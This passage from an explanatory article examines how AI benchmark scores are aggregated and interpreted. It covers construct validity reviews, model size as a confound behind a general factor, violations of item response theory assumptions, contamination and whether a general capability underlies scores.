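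Time horizons are easier to interpret than Epoch AI's index because they are measured in hours and minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index can combine many kinds of benchmark because it gives up such a unit.

When every model takes the same test, an index may rank them much as a simple pass rate would. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapted Epoch AI's method to compare AI agents on computer science research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and ranking the agents by pass rate gave almost the same order. These methods are mainly useful for comparing models that took different or much shorter tests.

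### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

More precise scores do not help if the questions measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded how each defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored answers and justified its conclusions.

Most of the articles (78.2 percent) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some 12.3 percent chose their questions entirely from data that happened to be available, and another 27.0 percent did so in part. Only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53.4 percent gave evidence of construct validity.

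These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately (.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the 46 articles that two of them read. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. Even so, disagreement between reviewers can't explain such a large shortage of statistical tests.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which they illustrate with GSM8K.

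| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | It clearly covers school maths problems, but does not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only the construct | Arithmetic slips can lower the score, so the benchmark could accept an expression instead of a number |
| Choose representative questions | The writers started from varied prompts and people checked the answers, but there are no reworded versions |
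| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The questions are new |
| Prepare for contamination | There is no secret set of questions, and models do much worse on new ones of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | The developers reported several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | The developers did not do this |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | They compared it with other maths tests, but did not explain how it relates to reasoning in general |

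Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths. The mistake is to treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning. Item response theory cannot detect this mistake, because questions can discriminate well between models while measuring something narrower than what the benchmark is named for.

### How model size can look like general ability

Researchers also use factor analysis to look for abilities that affect scores on many benchmarks. They often find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Such a factor is not necessarily general intelligence.

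Such a factor can appear even if the tests have no ability in common. In a school, pupils with bigger feet read better because they are older. Model size can have the same effect as age. Suppose that scores on an arithmetic test and a sarcasm-detection test each correlate at .70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and that nothing else connects them. The two tests will then correlate at .70 × .70 = .49. In a factor analysis that leaves out size, this correlation will look like a shared ability.

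Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance shared by the tasks, and model size explained 47 percent of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance.

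The results support a weaker claim than Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. Besides including size, the new model transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the curved relationship between ability and accuracy. When Kearns applied this transformation without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the transformation alone removed the dominant factor. In a separate check, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from .64 to .48. Something besides size must therefore connect the tasks, though the number of parameters is an imperfect measure of scale because language models also differ in how much training data their developers used.

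The evidence that the new model accounts for the scores better is also mixed. Including size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but made absolute fit slightly worse. Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .64).

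If greater size gives models more general ability, removing the effect of size also removes some of the real differences in that ability. Adjusting children's test scores for age has the same problem, because children become more capable as they grow up. Statistics on finished models cannot show whether greater size improves one general ability or many separate ones.

### When the assumptions fail

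The two-parameter model assumes that each language model has a single ability, θ, and that a language model with a higher θ has a better chance of success on every question. It therefore does not allow one language model to be better than another at some kinds of question and worse at others.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found clear violations of this assumption in the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions. Two models based on Llama 3 had almost the same accuracy, 64.97 and 64.85 percent, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. To describe such differences, the team used a statistical model that places language models and questions on a map. The closer a language model is to a question, the better its chance of answering it correctly, after allowing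 for the language model's overall performance and the question's difficulty.

Questions close together on this map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes", or the same correct label, such as "A". In a separate experiment with 18 models, this grouping was stronger when the researchers scored the probability of the label instead of the answer's text. Part of a benchmark score can therefore reflect a preference for certain labels, much like response bias on questionnaires. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers, but their ranks moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when the team removed the estimated effect of these preferences.

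Item response models also assume local independence, which means that ability is the only reason answers to different questions are related. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that paraphrases, questions about the same passage and questions that can be answered with the same narrow trick violate this assumption. The formula overcounts the information such questions add, so ability estimates look more precise than they are.

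Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few base models and share their mistakes, so they are not independent respondents, however researchers define a respondent. Suppose 3,000 models belong to families of 50, and answers to a question from models in the same family correlate at .20 beyond what their abilities explain. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 3,000 models provide as much information about that question as about 280 unrelated models would (3,000 / (1 + 49 × .20)).

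Land and Bikel reduced this problem by excluding models whose patterns of correct answers correlated at .80 or more. Li and colleagues tested its effect by removing all 321 models in the Mixtral family before estimating the item parameters. They then used ATLAS to predict these models' accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 in a random sample. The estimates transferred fairly well to a new family, although the remaining models may have included related models from the same developer.

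Ability is harder to estimate for newer models, because the population of models keeps changing. When Li and colleagues used only models released before May 2024 to estimate the item parameters, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 in a random sample to 0.126 for later models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the original models answered correctly, so it cannot separate models that are better than all the originals. Developers of adaptive tests therefore have to keep updating the item parameters.

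Contamination can also make an old question easier for new models without making them more able in general. If the question's recorded difficulty stays the same, an adaptive test will overestimate those models' ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can similarly overestimate models whose developers have trained them to do well on particular benchmarks.

The strength of the common factor may also change over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed four benchmarks and found that the first principal component, which is similar to a first factor, explained 92 percent of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64 percent for models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised, but the earlier group contained only eight models and the later group only four. With four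 models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

Even a strong and stable factor need not correspond to one mechanism. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical factor from the psychological claim that a single capacity causes it. In human research, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in mental test scores, and psychologists still disagree about the cause. One view is that every test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because the tests have some of these abilities in common.

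Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities for language models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A second, weaker component of the scores gives a little support to the contingent view. It distinguishes Claude models, which were relatively good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern fits what their developer prioritised, but the component was only borderline significant.

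The answer affects how well an index can predict performance on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues gave such prediction as one of their main reasons for borrowing from psychometrics. In a deep world, a high score should carry over to work that no developer has trained for, but in a contingent world it may not. Epoch AI proposes checking whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark, but outsiders rarely know what is unusual for a model because they cannot see its training data. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on different skills and see whether their scores on unrelated tasks also rise.
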